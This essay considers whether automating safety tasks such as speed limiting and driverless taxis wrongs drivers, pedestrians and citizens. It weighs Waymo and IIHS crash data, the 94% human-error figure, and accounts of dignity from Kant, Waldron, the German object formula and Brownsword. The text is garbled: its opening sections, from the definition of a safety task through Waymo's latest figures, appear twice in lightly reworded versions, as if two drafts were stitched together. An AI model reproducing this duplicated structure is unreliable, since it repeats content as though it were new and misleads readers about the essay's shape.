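# Human dignity, autonomy and responsibility when safety tasks are automated

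## What is handed over when a safety task is automated

A safety task is a task whose failure can injure or kill someone, such as keeping a car to the speed limit or keeping two aircraft apart. For most of the history of motoring, drivers did such tasks themselves, and the law punished them when they did them badly. Machines now do a growing share of this work. Some cars warn a speeding driver or hold the speed down, and in several American cities taxis drive with nobody at the wheel. People usually defend this change because it saves lives, but philosophers and lawyers have raised the worry that when a machine does what people used to do and answer for themselves, those people may lose something they were entitled to keep. That loss could wrong them even if the roads are safer. Judging this worry first requires knowing what people hand over to the machine.

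Joichi Ito, then director of the MIT Media Lab, defined automation in the National Academy of Engineering's *The Ethics of Automation* (2018) as a device or system that partially or fully accomplishes a function that a human operator previously carried out or conceivably could. The word "partially" matters because a machine can take over only some parts of a safety task.

*A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) gives the best-known division of such work. It distinguishes four stages, each of which can be automated to a different degree: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. With a speed limit, the first two stages combine into noticing, in which the driver reads the sign and the speedometer and sees that the car is over the limit. Deciding is choosing to slow down (or choosing not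 to, because an ambulance is close behind). Acting is lifting the foot off the accelerator. The model does not cover what comes afterwards, when someone has to pay the fine, or explain themselves to a court or a bereaved family. Answering for the result is therefore an addition to the model, and much of the moral argument depends on it.

The division also helps diagnose failures. A driverless car may break the speed limit because its software has the wrong limit for that road, or because speeding briefly is the only way to avoid a crash. *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues, 2020) draws this contrast for regulators. A speed camera records the same thing in both cases, although the wrong limit is a failure of noticing and the emergency manoeuvre may not be a failure.

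Other fields divide the work differently. An airliner's collision-avoidance system detects a converging aircraft and selects a climb or a descent, which the pilots normally fly by hand. A hospital monitor detects a problem, such as a patient's falling oxygen level, and sounds an alarm, but the nurse still decides how to respond and acts.

### Four cars

Four designs of car show how far the handover can go. A warning car beeps or shakes the pedal when it exceeds the limit. An overridable limiter holds the speed down until the driver sets it aside, for instance by pressing hard on the accelerator. A fixed limiter holds the speed down and offers no such escape. A driverless car does all of the driving. (European Union law already requires new cars to have either a warning or an overridable limiter.)

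| Design | Noticing | Deciding | Acting | Answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning car | Machine and driver | Driver | Driver | Driver |
| Overridable limiter | Machine and driver | Machine, unless the driver overrides it | Machine holds the speed down | Driver |
| Fixed limiter | Machine | Machine | Machine holds the speed down | Driver for the rest of the driving; open to dispute for the limit itself |
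| Driverless car | Machine | Machine | Machine | Nobody on board; open to dispute |

The table covers only one task, keeping to the speed limit. A driver whose car cannot exceed 50 still has to steer, brake and judge when 50 is too fast, such as in fog. A driverless car takes over these tasks too, so going from a fixed limiter to a driverless car is a far bigger change than going from an overridable limiter to a fixed one, even if the loss of the override is more noticeable.

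An override is a person's power to set aside what an automated system is doing or is about to do. Ito distinguished systems that propose an action and wait for approval from systems that begin to act and can then be stopped. The overridable limiter is the second kind, so if the driver does nothing, the machine's decision stands. The partly automated cars now on general sale fall between the limiters and the driverless car. They steer and brake, but as IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) explains, the driver must stay alert and ready to take over at all times.

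### Handing over the task and keeping the responsibility

A ship's captain who gives the wheel to a helmsman has delegated the steering but is still responsible if the ship runs aground. One can tell whether someone has delegated a task by looking at who, or what, now does the work. Whether they have also delegated the responsibility depends on what other people may fairly demand of them afterwards. That is harder to settle when the task goes to a machine, such as a speed limiter, because a machine cannot take a share of the blame as a helmsman can.

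Fisher and colleagues use a simple history to describe how tasks have moved from people to machines. The owner of a hammer controlled it completely, knew the rule against using it on other people, and could break that rule to defend a family. Users of more complex tools gave up control of basic operations but still decided for themselves whether to follow the rules. The owner of a self-driving car must also delegate to it the requirement to obey the traffic rules. On their account, responsibility has so far stayed with the human, who must take it up again if the car fails in a dangerous situation or encounters a safety dilemma. This works only if there is a person in the car who can do so, which is not the case in an empty taxi.

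Even with someone in the driver's seat, the arrangement can be unfair. Ito described a supervisor on a dull road who could not realistically keep paying attention but is still responsible for the crash. People who study the ethics of these cars call this position the "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that takes the force of an impact. Something similar could happen with a speed limiter if its map is out of date and it allows 50 in a street where the limit is now 30. A driver who had come to rely on it would still get the fine, even though she had in practice stopped checking the limit herself.

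### Who might be wronged

Most discussion of lost agency concerns the driver relieved of the task, who may have bought the machine willingly or had it required by law. A pedestrian exposed to the machine gave up no task and never consented to its use, but he can object to the risk or to the way a machine imposes it. Koopman and Widen (2024) give an example of uneven exposure in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*. Of 74 incidents with driverless taxis that the San Francisco Fire Department reported, 11 took place around the Tenderloin, a small, poor district with many emergency calls.

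A citizen also lives under the machine's rules, whether or not she ever drives or meets a driverless car. She could complain that somebody else decided how safe is safe enough. The engineering definitions give her some grounds, because someone has to decide what society's moral concepts require. ISO 26262, a road vehicle safety standard that Koopman and Widen examine, defines safety as the absence of unreasonable risk, and unreasonable risk as risk that is unacceptable "according to valid societal moral concepts".

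One person can be a driver, a pedestrian and a citizen in a single afternoon, and a reply that satisfies her in one role may not satisfy her in another. "You agreed to this when you bought the car" answers her as a driver but not as a pedestrian.

### The case for handing it over

The World Health Organization's *Global status report on road safety 2023* put road deaths worldwide at about 1.19 million in 2021, more than 3,000 a day. Any complaint about automation has to be weighed against the possibility that it could reduce these deaths.

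The main peer-reviewed evidence comes from Waymo, the taxi company that began as Google's self-driving car project. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) covers 56.7 million miles that Waymo's cars drove up to January 2025 with nobody in the driver's seat. It sorts the crashes into eleven types and compares them with police-reported crashes of human drivers on the same types of road in the same places. Injury crashes between vehicles at intersections were 96% rarer for Waymo's cars (95% confidence interval 87 to 99%). Injury crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists were also significantly rarer, as were single-vehicle crashes, and no type was significantly more common. The researchers work for Waymo, which supplied the mileage, but the crash data come from reports that federal regulators require and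 publish.

Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) provide an outside check in *Rise of the machines*, a July 2026 preprint that a journal has yet to accept. They work at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American insurers fund. They read the reports of 736 crashes involving several companies' cars and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police after each one. The answer was yes or possibly yes for about 22%. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles, which is 68% below the rate of 4.06 for human drivers. Waymo's rate was 76% lower in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin, where Waymo had two such crashes, there was almost no difference. Three crashes involved cyclists, too few to show whether cyclists were better or worse off.

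Waymo's own latest figures cover 271.3 million miles through June 2026. They show 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or worse than human drivers would have had over the same distance, or about 3 crashes instead of the expected 58. The company says it has not yet driven enough miles to test deaths separately. The argument gets its force from the prospect of fewer people being killed, but nobody has yet measured that reduction. It is inferred from fewer people being hurt, which I think most safety researchers would consider reasonable.

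## What is handed over when a safety task is automated

A safety task, such as keeping a car to the speed limit or keeping two aircraft apart, is one whose failure can injure or kill someone. For most of the history of motoring, drivers did such tasks themselves, and the law punished them for doing them badly. Machines now do a growing share of this work. Some cars warn a speeding driver or hold the speed down, and in several American cities taxis drive with nobody at the wheel. The usual defence of this change is that it saves lives. Philosophers and lawyers have raised the worry that when a machine does what people used to do and answer for themselves, those people may lose something they were entitled to keep, and that this could wrong them even if the roads are safer. Judging this worry first requires knowing what people hand over to the machine.

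Joichi Ito, then director of the MIT Media Lab, defined automation in the National Academy of Engineering's *The Ethics of Automation* (2018) as a device or system that performs, partially or fully, a function that a human operator previously carried out or conceivably could. The word "partially" matters because a safety task has parts, and a machine can take over only some of them.

*A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) provides the best-known division of such work into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. A designer can automate each stage to a different degree. With a speed limit, the first two stages merge into noticing, as the driver reads the sign and the speedometer and sees that the car is over the limit. Deciding is choosing whether to slow down (the driver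 may choose not to because an ambulance is close behind), and acting is lifting the foot off the accelerator. The model doesn't cover what comes afterwards, when someone has to pay the fine, or explain themselves to a court or a bereaved family. Answering for the result is therefore an addition to the model, and much of the moral argument depends on it.

The division also helps in diagnosing failures. *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes a driverless car that breaks the speed limit because its software has the wrong limit for that road from one that speeds briefly because that is the only way to avoid a crash. A speed camera would record both as speeding, but the first is a failure of noticing and the second may not be a failure.

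Other fields divide the work differently. An airliner's collision-avoidance system detects a converging aircraft and selects a climb or a descent, which the pilots then normally fly by hand. A hospital monitor only detects a problem, such as a patient's falling oxygen level, and sounds an alarm, leaving the nurse to decide what to do and do it.

### Four cars

Four designs of car show how far the handover can go. A warning car beeps or shakes the pedal when it exceeds the limit. An overridable limiter holds the speed down until the driver sets it aside, for instance by pressing hard on the accelerator. A fixed limiter holds the speed down and offers no such escape. A driverless car does all of the driving. (European Union law already requires new cars to have either a warning or an overridable limiter.)

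| Design | Noticing | Deciding | Acting | Answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning car | Machine and driver | Driver | Driver | Driver |
| Overridable limiter | Machine and driver | Machine, unless the driver overrides it | Machine holds the speed down | Driver |
| Fixed limiter | Machine | Machine | Machine holds the speed down | Driver for the rest of the driving; open to dispute for the limit itself |
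| Driverless car | Machine | Machine | Machine | Nobody on board; open to dispute |

The table covers only one task, keeping to the speed limit. A driver whose car cannot exceed 50 still has to steer, brake and judge when 50 is too fast, as in fog. A driverless car takes over these tasks too, so going from a fixed limiter to a driverless car is a far bigger change than going from an overridable limiter to a fixed one, even if the loss of the override is more noticeable.

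An override is a person's power to set aside what an automated system is doing or is about to do. Ito distinguished systems that propose an action and wait for approval from systems that begin to act and leave the operator to stop them. The overridable limiter is the second kind, so the machine's decision stands if the driver does nothing. The partly automated cars now on general sale fall between the limiters and the driverless car. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) explains in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that these cars steer and brake but require a driver to stay alert and ready to take over at all times.

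### Handing over the task and keeping the responsibility

A ship's captain who gives the wheel to a helmsman has delegated the steering, but still answers for it if the ship runs aground. Whether someone has delegated a task is a fact we can check by looking at who, or what, now does the work. To decide whether they have also delegated the responsibility, we have to ask what other people may fairly demand of them afterwards. This is harder when a machine does the work, because a speed limiter cannot take a share of the blame as a helmsman can.

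Fisher and colleagues describe how tasks have gradually shifted to machines, starting with the hammer. Its owner controlled it completely, knew the rule against using it on other people, and could break that rule to defend a family. Users of more complex tools gave up control of basic operations but still decided for themselves whether to follow the rules. The owner of a self-driving car must also delegate to it the requirement to obey the traffic rules. On their account, responsibility has so far stayed with humans, in that it passes back to them if the car fails in a dangerous situation or meets a safety dilemma. That works only if there is a human in the car who could take it up, so it does not work in an empty taxi.

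The arrangement can be unfair even with someone in the driver's seat. Ito described a supervisor on a dull road who could not realistically keep paying attention but is still responsible for the crash. People who study the ethics of these cars call this position the "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that takes the force of an impact. Something similar could happen with a limiter. If its map is out of date and it allows 50 in a street where the limit is now 30, a driver who had come to rely on it is still fined, though she had in practice stopped doing the task herself.

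### Who might be wronged

The driver relieved of the task is the most obvious person to complain, and most discussion of lost agency is about her. She may have bought the machine willingly, or the law may have required it in her car. A pedestrian exposed to the machine gave up no task and did not agree to its use, but he can object to the risk or to the way a machine imposes it. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) describes a case where that exposure was uneven. Of 74 incidents with driverless taxis that the San Francisco Fire Department reported, 11 took place around the Tenderloin, a small, disadvantaged district with a large number of emergency calls.

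A citizen lives under the machine's rules even if she never drives or encounters a driverless car. She could complain that somebody else decided how safe is safe enough. The engineering definitions give her some grounds for this, because someone has to decide what society's moral concepts require in order to apply them. ISO 26262, a road vehicle safety standard that Koopman and Widen examine, defines safety as the absence of unreasonable risk, and unreasonable risk as risk that is unacceptable "according to valid societal moral concepts".

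One person can be a driver, a pedestrian and a citizen in a single afternoon, and a reply that satisfies her in one role may not satisfy her in another. "You agreed to this when you bought the car" answers her as a driver but not as a pedestrian.

### The case for handing it over

The World Health Organization's *Global status report on road safety 2023* estimates that about 1.19 million people died on the world's roads in 2021, more than 3,000 a day. Any objection to automation has to be weighed against the possibility that it would reduce those deaths.

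The main peer-reviewed evidence concerns Waymo, the taxi company that began as Google's self-driving car project. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) examined 56.7 million miles that Waymo's cars drove up to January 2025 with nobody in the driver's seat. It sorted the crashes into eleven types and compared them with police-reported crashes of human drivers on the same types of road in the same places. Collisions between vehicles at intersections that injured someone were 96% rarer for Waymo (confidence interval 87 to 99%). Injury crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists were also significantly rarer, as were single-vehicle crashes, and no type was significantly more common. Waymo did the research and supplied the mileage, but federal regulators require and publish the crash reports.

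IIHS, which American insurers fund, released an outside check as a preprint in July 2026. For *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the reports of 736 crashes involving several companies' cars and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police after each one. The answer was yes or maybe for about 22%. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of these crashes in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles, which is 68% lower than the human drivers' rate of 4.06. Waymo's rate was 76% lower in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco. There was almost no difference in Austin, where Waymo had two such crashes. Three crashes involved cyclists, too few to show whether cyclists were better or worse off. The researchers acknowledge that their judgments of the reports were subjective, and the comparison leaves out freeways.

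Waymo's newest figures cover 271.3 million miles driven through June 2026. Its cars had about 3 crashes that caused serious injury or death, 95% fewer than the 58 expected of human drivers over the same distance. The company acknowledges that it has not yet driven enough miles to test deaths separately. The argument gets its force from fewer people being killed, which nobody has yet measured, though it is a reasonable inference from fewer people being hurt.

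Some biases in these numbers make driverless cars look safer than they are. Around half of Waymo's cars in the IIHS sample were empty when they crashed, so there were fewer people to injure. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026), a single-author preprint, estimates that empty cars explain about 42% of the gap between driverless and human crashes in how often a crash injures somebody. Empty cars cannot explain why airbag deployments fell by the same 82% as injury crashes in Waymo's figures, because airbag deployments do not depend on anyone being inside. Another bias makes driverless cars look less safe, because Waymo's cars drive a lot late at night, when human drivers crash most. *Do time of day and day of week matter*, by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, is also company research. It calculates that people driving in the same places at the same hours would crash 1.41 to 1.71 times as often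 as the average.

More important for the moral argument, Waymo's record does not carry over to automation in general. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that an open-source driverless system, tested in simulation and on a track, crashed roughly 1,000 times as often per mile as the average human driver. Crash counts also miss some harms that don't involve a collision. Streetsblog's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) lists cars that blocked emergency vehicles or drove past school buses. Teoh and colleagues point out that the human average includes drunk and distracted drivers. A sober, careful driver who gives up the wheel therefore gains less than 68%.

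### Human error and the 90% figure

Advocates often argue that because human error causes over 90% of crashes, automation could prevent 90% of them. *Sensors in Self-Driving Vehicles*, a 2026 review, makes a similar argument, with "the majority" in place of a number. The number usually comes from a 2015 brief by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the American road-safety regulator, which assigned the "critical reason" for 94% of the crashes it studied to the driver. The critical reason is often just the last failure in a chain, and the agency warned against reading it as the cause. If a driver pulls out too late and crashes at a junction where a hedge hides the traffic, the last failure is hers, but cutting the hedge might also have prevented the crash.

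Suppose, though, that the figure is sound. Let *h* be the share of today's crashes that involve human error, *p* the fraction of those that automation prevents, and *n* the new crashes it causes, as a share of today's total. Leaving aside crashes without human error, the net reduction is

*h* × *p* − *n*

and with *h* at 0.94 this comes to 94% only if *p* is exactly 1 and *n* is exactly 0.

There are good reasons to expect *p* to fall short. Automating one car does not prevent mistakes by the driver behind it. In the IIHS study, Waymo's cars ran into the back of other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, but other vehicles ran into the back of Waymo's cars only 40% less often, and the second difference could be due to chance. Drivers of partly automated cars also still make many errors. *Characteristics of media-reported road traffic crashes involving low-level automated vehicles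 in China* found distracted driving among the causes of 28.7% of reported crashes with partly automated cars, against 9.8% with other vehicles. Those shares are rough because journalists choose which crashes to report, and they do not show that the automation caused the distraction. A speed limiter prevents an even narrower range of errors, since a driver can stay below the limit and still go too fast for the conditions.

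*n* is not zero either. Koopman and Widen describe a driverless taxi that lost track of a pedestrian it had just struck and dragged her as it pulled over, and another that tracked the front half of an articulated bus, ignored the back half and drove into it. Human drivers make such mistakes too, but the 94% figure can't be used to predict how often a machine will, because it counts only the hazards that drivers failed to handle. A machine must also handle the far larger number that drivers noticed and dealt with, which left no crashes to count.

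Waymo's results show that the reduction can still be very large, more than 90% for some types of crash. Its size has to be measured for a particular system on particular roads.

Even if a future system prevented 90% of crashes, or all of them, three complaints would still need an answer. The dignity complaint is that using a machine to make people behave safely treats them as things to steer, when they are capable of choosing to do right. The autonomy complaint is that the machine takes away decisions people were entitled to make for their own reasons. The responsibility complaint is that when the machine fails, someone may be hurt and there may be nobody who can properly answer for it. The democratic reply is that people have no grounds to object to what they lose, so long as citizens control the safety standards the machines must meet.

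## What human dignity means and how automation might violate it

Whether a speed limiter can violate human dignity depends on what dignity means, and lawyers and philosophers use the word in several ways. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Human Dignity* contrasts dignity that empowers people, by giving them rights against the state, with dignity that constrains them. The standard example of constraint is a ban on "dwarf tossing", an entertainment in which people throw a person with dwarfism, who may be willing and paid. The contrast matters for cars because someone who buys a driverless car has agreed to the automation, and her agreement rules out a violation of dignity on only some accounts.

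An account of dignity has to explain what violates dignity, who can violate it, and whether an act still violates it when the person consents. The four accounts below differ on these questions. The fixed limiter and the driverless car are the test cases for each.

### Dignity and price

In *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Immanuel Kant distinguishes what has a price from what has dignity. An equivalent can replace something that has a price, as another car or a sum of money can replace a stolen car, but nothing can replace what has dignity. In *Philosophical foundations for digital ethics and AI Ethics*, Hanna and Kazim (2021) compare this difference to the one between ordinary and infinite numbers, so no amount of money can add up to the worth of a person.

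Kant attributes dignity only to morality and to humanity insofar as it is capable of morality. Human beings are subject to the moral law, but they also make it, because they can work out by reason what everyone should do and hold themselves to it. Kant calls this capacity autonomy and bases dignity on it. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2004) emphasizes the freedom of obeying only laws one makes oneself. Kantian autonomy is much narrower than personal autonomy, which is governing one's own life by one's own reasons. Someone who drives through a village at 90 for fun is exercising personal autonomy, but she is not following a law that she could want everyone to follow.

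On this account, someone violates a person's dignity by using that person merely as a means. Anyone can do this to others, or even to themselves. In Kant's example, someone who makes a lying promise uses the person who believes it, because the believer cannot share a purpose he doesn't know about. A man's consent to being maimed does not make it right to maim him, because Kant denies that people may dispose of the humanity in their own person. Nor does a person's unwillingness prove that his dignity has been violated. Kant rejects the golden rule as a basic principle partly because a criminal could use it to argue against the judge who punishes him.

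This last point counts against a driver who resents her fixed limiter. She can share its purpose of preventing her from killing anybody, and she could give herself a law against endangering other people. Her dignity also rests on her capacity for morality, which the limiter does not affect, though it removes an occasion for using it. A passenger in a driverless car gives up steering, as she does whenever she takes a train.

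A pedestrian could have a better Kantian complaint if a company put unfinished driving software on public streets to learn from its mistakes and told residents that the software was ready. The residents would be part of an experiment whose purpose they could not share, because the company had lied to them about it. But the company would wrong them just as much by secretly testing new brakes on cars with human drivers, so the wrong comes from the deception rather than from automation.

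### A rank that everyone holds

In *Dignity, Rank, and Rights*, the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron (2009) thinks that Kant's passage about price is about worth, and that "dignity" is a better name for a status. The word used to describe the rank of kings, bishops and judges. Waldron hypothesizes that modern law kept this high rank and gave it to everybody. Chivalry might once have protected a captured knight, while captors would probably have slaughtered a common soldier. The Geneva Conventions now prohibit humiliating treatment of any captive.

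Treating someone as having a lower rank than this violates her dignity. Waldron's examples are degrading treatment in custody, public attacks on a group's basic standing, and discrimination that turns people into second-class citizens. Officials can do all of these, and private citizens can do some. His comparison of human dignity to a judge's dignity suggests that a person could consent to waive a particular right but could not give up the rank it comes from. A judge may choose to ignore an insult, but she cannot abolish the rules on contempt of court for a friend, because they protect her office.

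A fixed limiter in every car lowers nobody's rank, because a duke's car slows down at the same sign as everyone else's. It would be different if ministers exempted their own cars. A driver could still object that people owe deference to someone of high rank, and that a limiter which ignores her foot on the accelerator shows her none. The trouble is that the pedestrian in front of her has the same rank. When equals need the same street for different purposes, a rule that binds all of them is not a slight to any of them. (Waldron also argues that law respects people by leaving them to apply its rules to their own conduct. That is a more serious objection to the fixed limiter, and it depends on what following a rule involves.)

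It is hard to see why riding in a driverless car should demean a passenger, since being driven used to be a privilege of rank. People outside the car could have a complaint about dignity if a city accepted risks in a poor district that it would refuse in a rich one because it thought the poor district's residents mattered less. The incidents around the Tenderloin in San Francisco raise that question, but a count of incidents can't show why they happened there.

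A reviewer of Waldron's account in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews asks whether a rank with nobody below it is still a rank, and argues that a person's moral worth could itself be a reason to respect her. Bader, in *The dignity of humanity*, interprets even Kant's dignity as a status rather than a kind of value. If Bader is right, Waldron's view is closer to Kant's than Waldron thinks. That would not change the verdicts on the cars, because they depend on how people use and regard one another.

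### Never a mere object

Article 1 of Germany's constitution, the Basic Law of 1949, declares human dignity inviolable and obliges all state authority to respect and protect it. The best-known test for a violation comes from the constitutional lawyer Günter Dürig, whose article *Der Grundrechtssatz von der Menschenwürde* (Dürig, 1956) set out a system of basic rights built on Article 1. Under his "object formula", a recognisably Kantian idea, degrading an actual human being to an object, a mere means or a replaceable quantity violates dignity. According to Durner's lecture notes, *Staatsrecht II*, the Federal Constitutional Court uses a narrower version, under which the state must not make a person its mere object in a way that calls into question, in principle, his standing as a subject.

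The formula identifies violations of dignity without defining dignity itself. This made sense after 1945, when the drafters of the Basic Law were thinking of deportations and shootings, but the formula is much harder to apply in ordinary life. Horst Dreier, in the *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung* (2001), notes that it is circular, because the German word for "degrade" already contains the word for "dignity". He also asks whether people can avoid treating one another as objects in everyday life. In a ruling on wiretapping, the court similarly conceded that the law often makes people comply without regard to their interests, and that this alone does not violate their dignity.

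The court has good reason to be strict about what counts as a violation of dignity, because it does not allow anyone to balance dignity against other goods. If a fixed limiter violated dignity, a German legislature could not require it, however many lives it saved. Dreier worries that people will invoke such a powerful right over trifles. For example, one man took his case through three courts because an automated system for official letters printed the "ö" in his name as "oe".

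The state is the main party that could violate human dignity. Because it must also protect dignity, it could be at fault for what it allows a car company to do. A person's consent may not rule out a violation, since German courts have banned fairground-style shows even though the performers took part voluntarily and denied that the shows violated their dignity. Dreier objects that such rulings take away a person's authority to decide what violates her own dignity.

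The fixed limiter makes a driver comply with the law regardless of her wishes, which the court said was not enough to violate dignity. She can still challenge the law in court and campaign against it, so she keeps her standing as a subject. The driverless car's software classes both pedestrians and traffic cones as "objects", but that is only the engineers' term and does not in itself degrade pedestrians. A human driver who mistakes a pedestrian for a lamp post has made a dangerous error without degrading him. Software that treated people as interchangeable units when choosing whom to hit would be closer to what Dürig had in mind, and the court's 2006 judgment on shooting down hijacked airliners is relevant to that case.

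### The conditions of moral choice

The English legal scholar Roger Brownsword, in *From Erewhon to AlphaGo*, asks whether smart machines threaten human dignity, and starts by separating different uses of the word. One of these, which he calls HD1, is respect for the conditions people need in order to become moral agents and act as such. He thinks people show their dignity most clearly when they do what they judge to be right although they could have done wrong. HD1 does not specify what is right, so he expects people who disagree about morality to accept it as a condition of having any moral community.

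Brownsword's other uses of "dignity" each support one side in ethical disputes. HD2a treats dignity as the basis of people's rights, while HD2b treats it as a source of duties, including duties to one's community and to oneself. He imagines a driverless car designed to help people end their lives, which supporters of HD2a would permit and supporters of HD2b would oppose.

Consent works differently in each case. It cannot excuse damage to the conditions that HD1 protects, because everyone depends on them, just as one villager cannot consent to the poisoning of a shared well. Brownsword expects regulators to protect these conditions, whoever threatens them. Consent often answers a complaint under HD2a, if the person was really free to refuse. It carries much less weight under HD2b, because people cannot simply release themselves from what they owe others.

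The fixed limiter takes away an opportunity to do wrong, so it directly tests HD1. Brownsword describes two camps. "Unrestricted moralists" want people to do right freely in everything, so they see forced compliance as a step in the wrong direction. "Restricted moralists" can accept a technical fix if it protects the basic conditions of human life and agency. Since speed limits protect lives, a restricted moralist could accept the fixed limiter. Brownsword does not settle the disagreement.

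The restricted view seems more plausible for a single device, because the driver still has many moral decisions to make, such as whether to drive after two drinks or whether to stop for someone who is hurt. Brownsword worries more about a state that manages conduct by technology on a large scale. He compares this to turning up the temperature from cool to warm to hot, where each step is only a matter of degree but people are not comfortable at every temperature.

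He is fairly relaxed about the driverless car if the community has debated and agreed how it should behave, which he calls a social licence, because people have then made the moral judgments themselves in advance. But he says a car might prevent someone from doing a good deed, such as stopping to help a stranger or rushing someone to hospital, and suggests that passengers may need an override for this. The same argument applies to the fixed limiter, though less is at stake. Driving 10 kilometres at a steady 70 km/h instead of 50 saves about three and a half minutes, which would rarely matter except in an emergency such as heavy bleeding.

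The table applies each account to both cars. It assumes that the cars work about as well as their makers claim.

| Account | Who can violate dignity | Does consent remove the violation? | Fixed limiter | Driverless car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kant | Anyone, including the person herself | Not always | No violation | No violation for passengers; a violation if a company tricks pedestrians into being test subjects |
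| Waldron | Officials and private citizens | Perhaps for a particular right, not for the rank | No violation if it applies to everyone | No violation for passengers; a violation if a city exposes some people to more risk because it thinks they matter less |
| Object formula | The state, by what it does or fails to prevent | Not always | No violation | No violation, unless the software treats people as interchangeable |
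| Brownsword's HD1 (conditions of moral choice) | Anyone; regulators must prevent it | No | Disputed; probably no violation from one device | No violation if the community agreed how it behaves and passengers can stop to help |
| Brownsword's HD2a (rights) | Anyone | Often, if the person was free to refuse | No violation, as nobody has a right to endanger others | No violation for willing passengers; pedestrians keep their right to safety |
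| Brownsword's HD2b (duties) | Anyone, including the person herself | Usually not | No violation, as it helps drivers to keep a duty to others | Depends on what people use it for |

### Does handing a task to a machine demean anyone?

None of these accounts implies that a car demeans people just because a machine does the work. People often make that inference, but it needs a further premise about what someone is treating the person as. For the fixed limiter, the full argument would be that legislators who require it treat drivers as less than they are, for example as livestock or children, and that this demeans them. The limiter's being automatic doesn't establish this, because a limiter has no opinion of drivers. Any contempt has to come from the people who design or require it.

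Lifts are a counterexample to the inference without the premise. They used to have attendants, who closed the gate and worked the lever. Passengers now press a button, and the doors are designed to stay shut between floors even if somebody wants to get out. A machine has taken over a safety task and there is no override for the passenger, just as with the fixed limiter, but nobody feels demeaned by taking the lift to the fourth floor. (The attendants lost their jobs, which is a different complaint.)

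Door locks are a better counterexample than lifts, because someone could reply that operating a lift, unlike keeping to the speed limit, was never a test of character. Staying out of other people's houses is a moral duty, and a good lock makes that duty very hard to break. Brownsword sees no reason to think that locks and safes fatally damaged the conditions for moral community in earlier centuries. Passers-by have no cause to feel insulted either, because the owner has locked the door against everyone without judging them in particular.

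A lock can demean someone when its owner uses it to single them out. A host who locks the drawers only when one guest comes to stay is treating that guest as a thief, even though the lock works the same way as it always does.

A real case of automated dismissal has the same structure. Stahl, Schroeder and Rodrigues (2023), in *Dignity*, describe what happened in 2017 to Ibrahim Diallo, who worked in Los Angeles. An automated system dismissed him because an employee who had left the company had failed to approve an action. His access card stopped working, and security staff escorted him out of the building. He was out of work for three weeks before his manager found the mistake. Diallo complained that he had been removed "like a thief", which supplies the missing premise that the treatment was demeaning, though a spiteful clerk could have demeaned him in the same way without a computer.

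Care robots that take over tasks people used to do can support or threaten dignity. Stahl and colleagues discuss Amanda Sharkey's argument that a robot can increase an elderly person's dignity by moving them from bed to wheelchair, which helps them to get about and see people. But Sharkey worries that a robot pet, if it replaces human company, could lead carers to see the same person as a child.

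A government can require a fixed limiter without showing contempt for drivers. A driver who says the government doesn't trust her would be right in a sense, but people also guard against their own lapses without despising themselves, as when they set an alarm clock. A legislator can require limiters in all cars while believing that most drivers are decent and that all of them are sometimes distracted. The driver would need more evidence to show that the requirement expresses contempt, such as what the legislators said about drivers or which drivers they chose to cover.

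### The case against using the word

If the argument depends entirely on the missing premise, the word "dignity" may add nothing to it. Ruth Macklin, an American bioethicist, argued in a 2003 editorial in the *British Medical Journal* that dignity is a useless concept. She thought ethicists could drop it without losing any content, because respect for autonomy already covers everything useful in it. The psychologist Steven Pinker, in *The Stupidity of Dignity* (2008), called dignity "a squishy, subjective notion". He also accused its defenders of contradicting themselves, because they object to slavery on the grounds that it takes away a person's dignity but also insist that nothing can take it away.

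Jon Rueda and colleagues (2025) made a similar case in *Why dignity is a troubling concept for AI ethics*. Green, who disagrees with them in *Is Dignity a Bad Idea for AI Ethics?*, says they think appeals to dignity often stop a conversation by arousing strong feelings, or stand in for a more concrete claim about equality, autonomy or harm.

Pinker's charge of contradiction is the easiest of these objections to answer. Waldron compares dignity to legal freedom. A free man who is enslaved by mistake is still free in law, which is why his captors must release him. In the same way, "dignity" can refer both to a status and to the demand that others respect it. According to Dreier, the German Constitutional Court similarly holds that nobody can take away a person's dignity, but that others can violate the claim to respect that comes from it.

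Macklin's objection is harder to answer. Waldron says that Macklin and Pinker are politically annoyed with Catholics and others who use the word to oppose stem-cell research, which may be true but doesn't show that the word adds anything. Hanna and Kazim try to refute the sceptic by asking whether she would consent to being beheaded merely because of her skin colour. She would say no, and they argue that any adequate reason she gave would amount to an appeal to her own dignity. But Macklin could reply, without mentioning dignity, that beheading her would be wrong because it would end her life against her will. Their argument may work against someone who thinks it acceptable to treat people as things, but Macklin doesn't think that.

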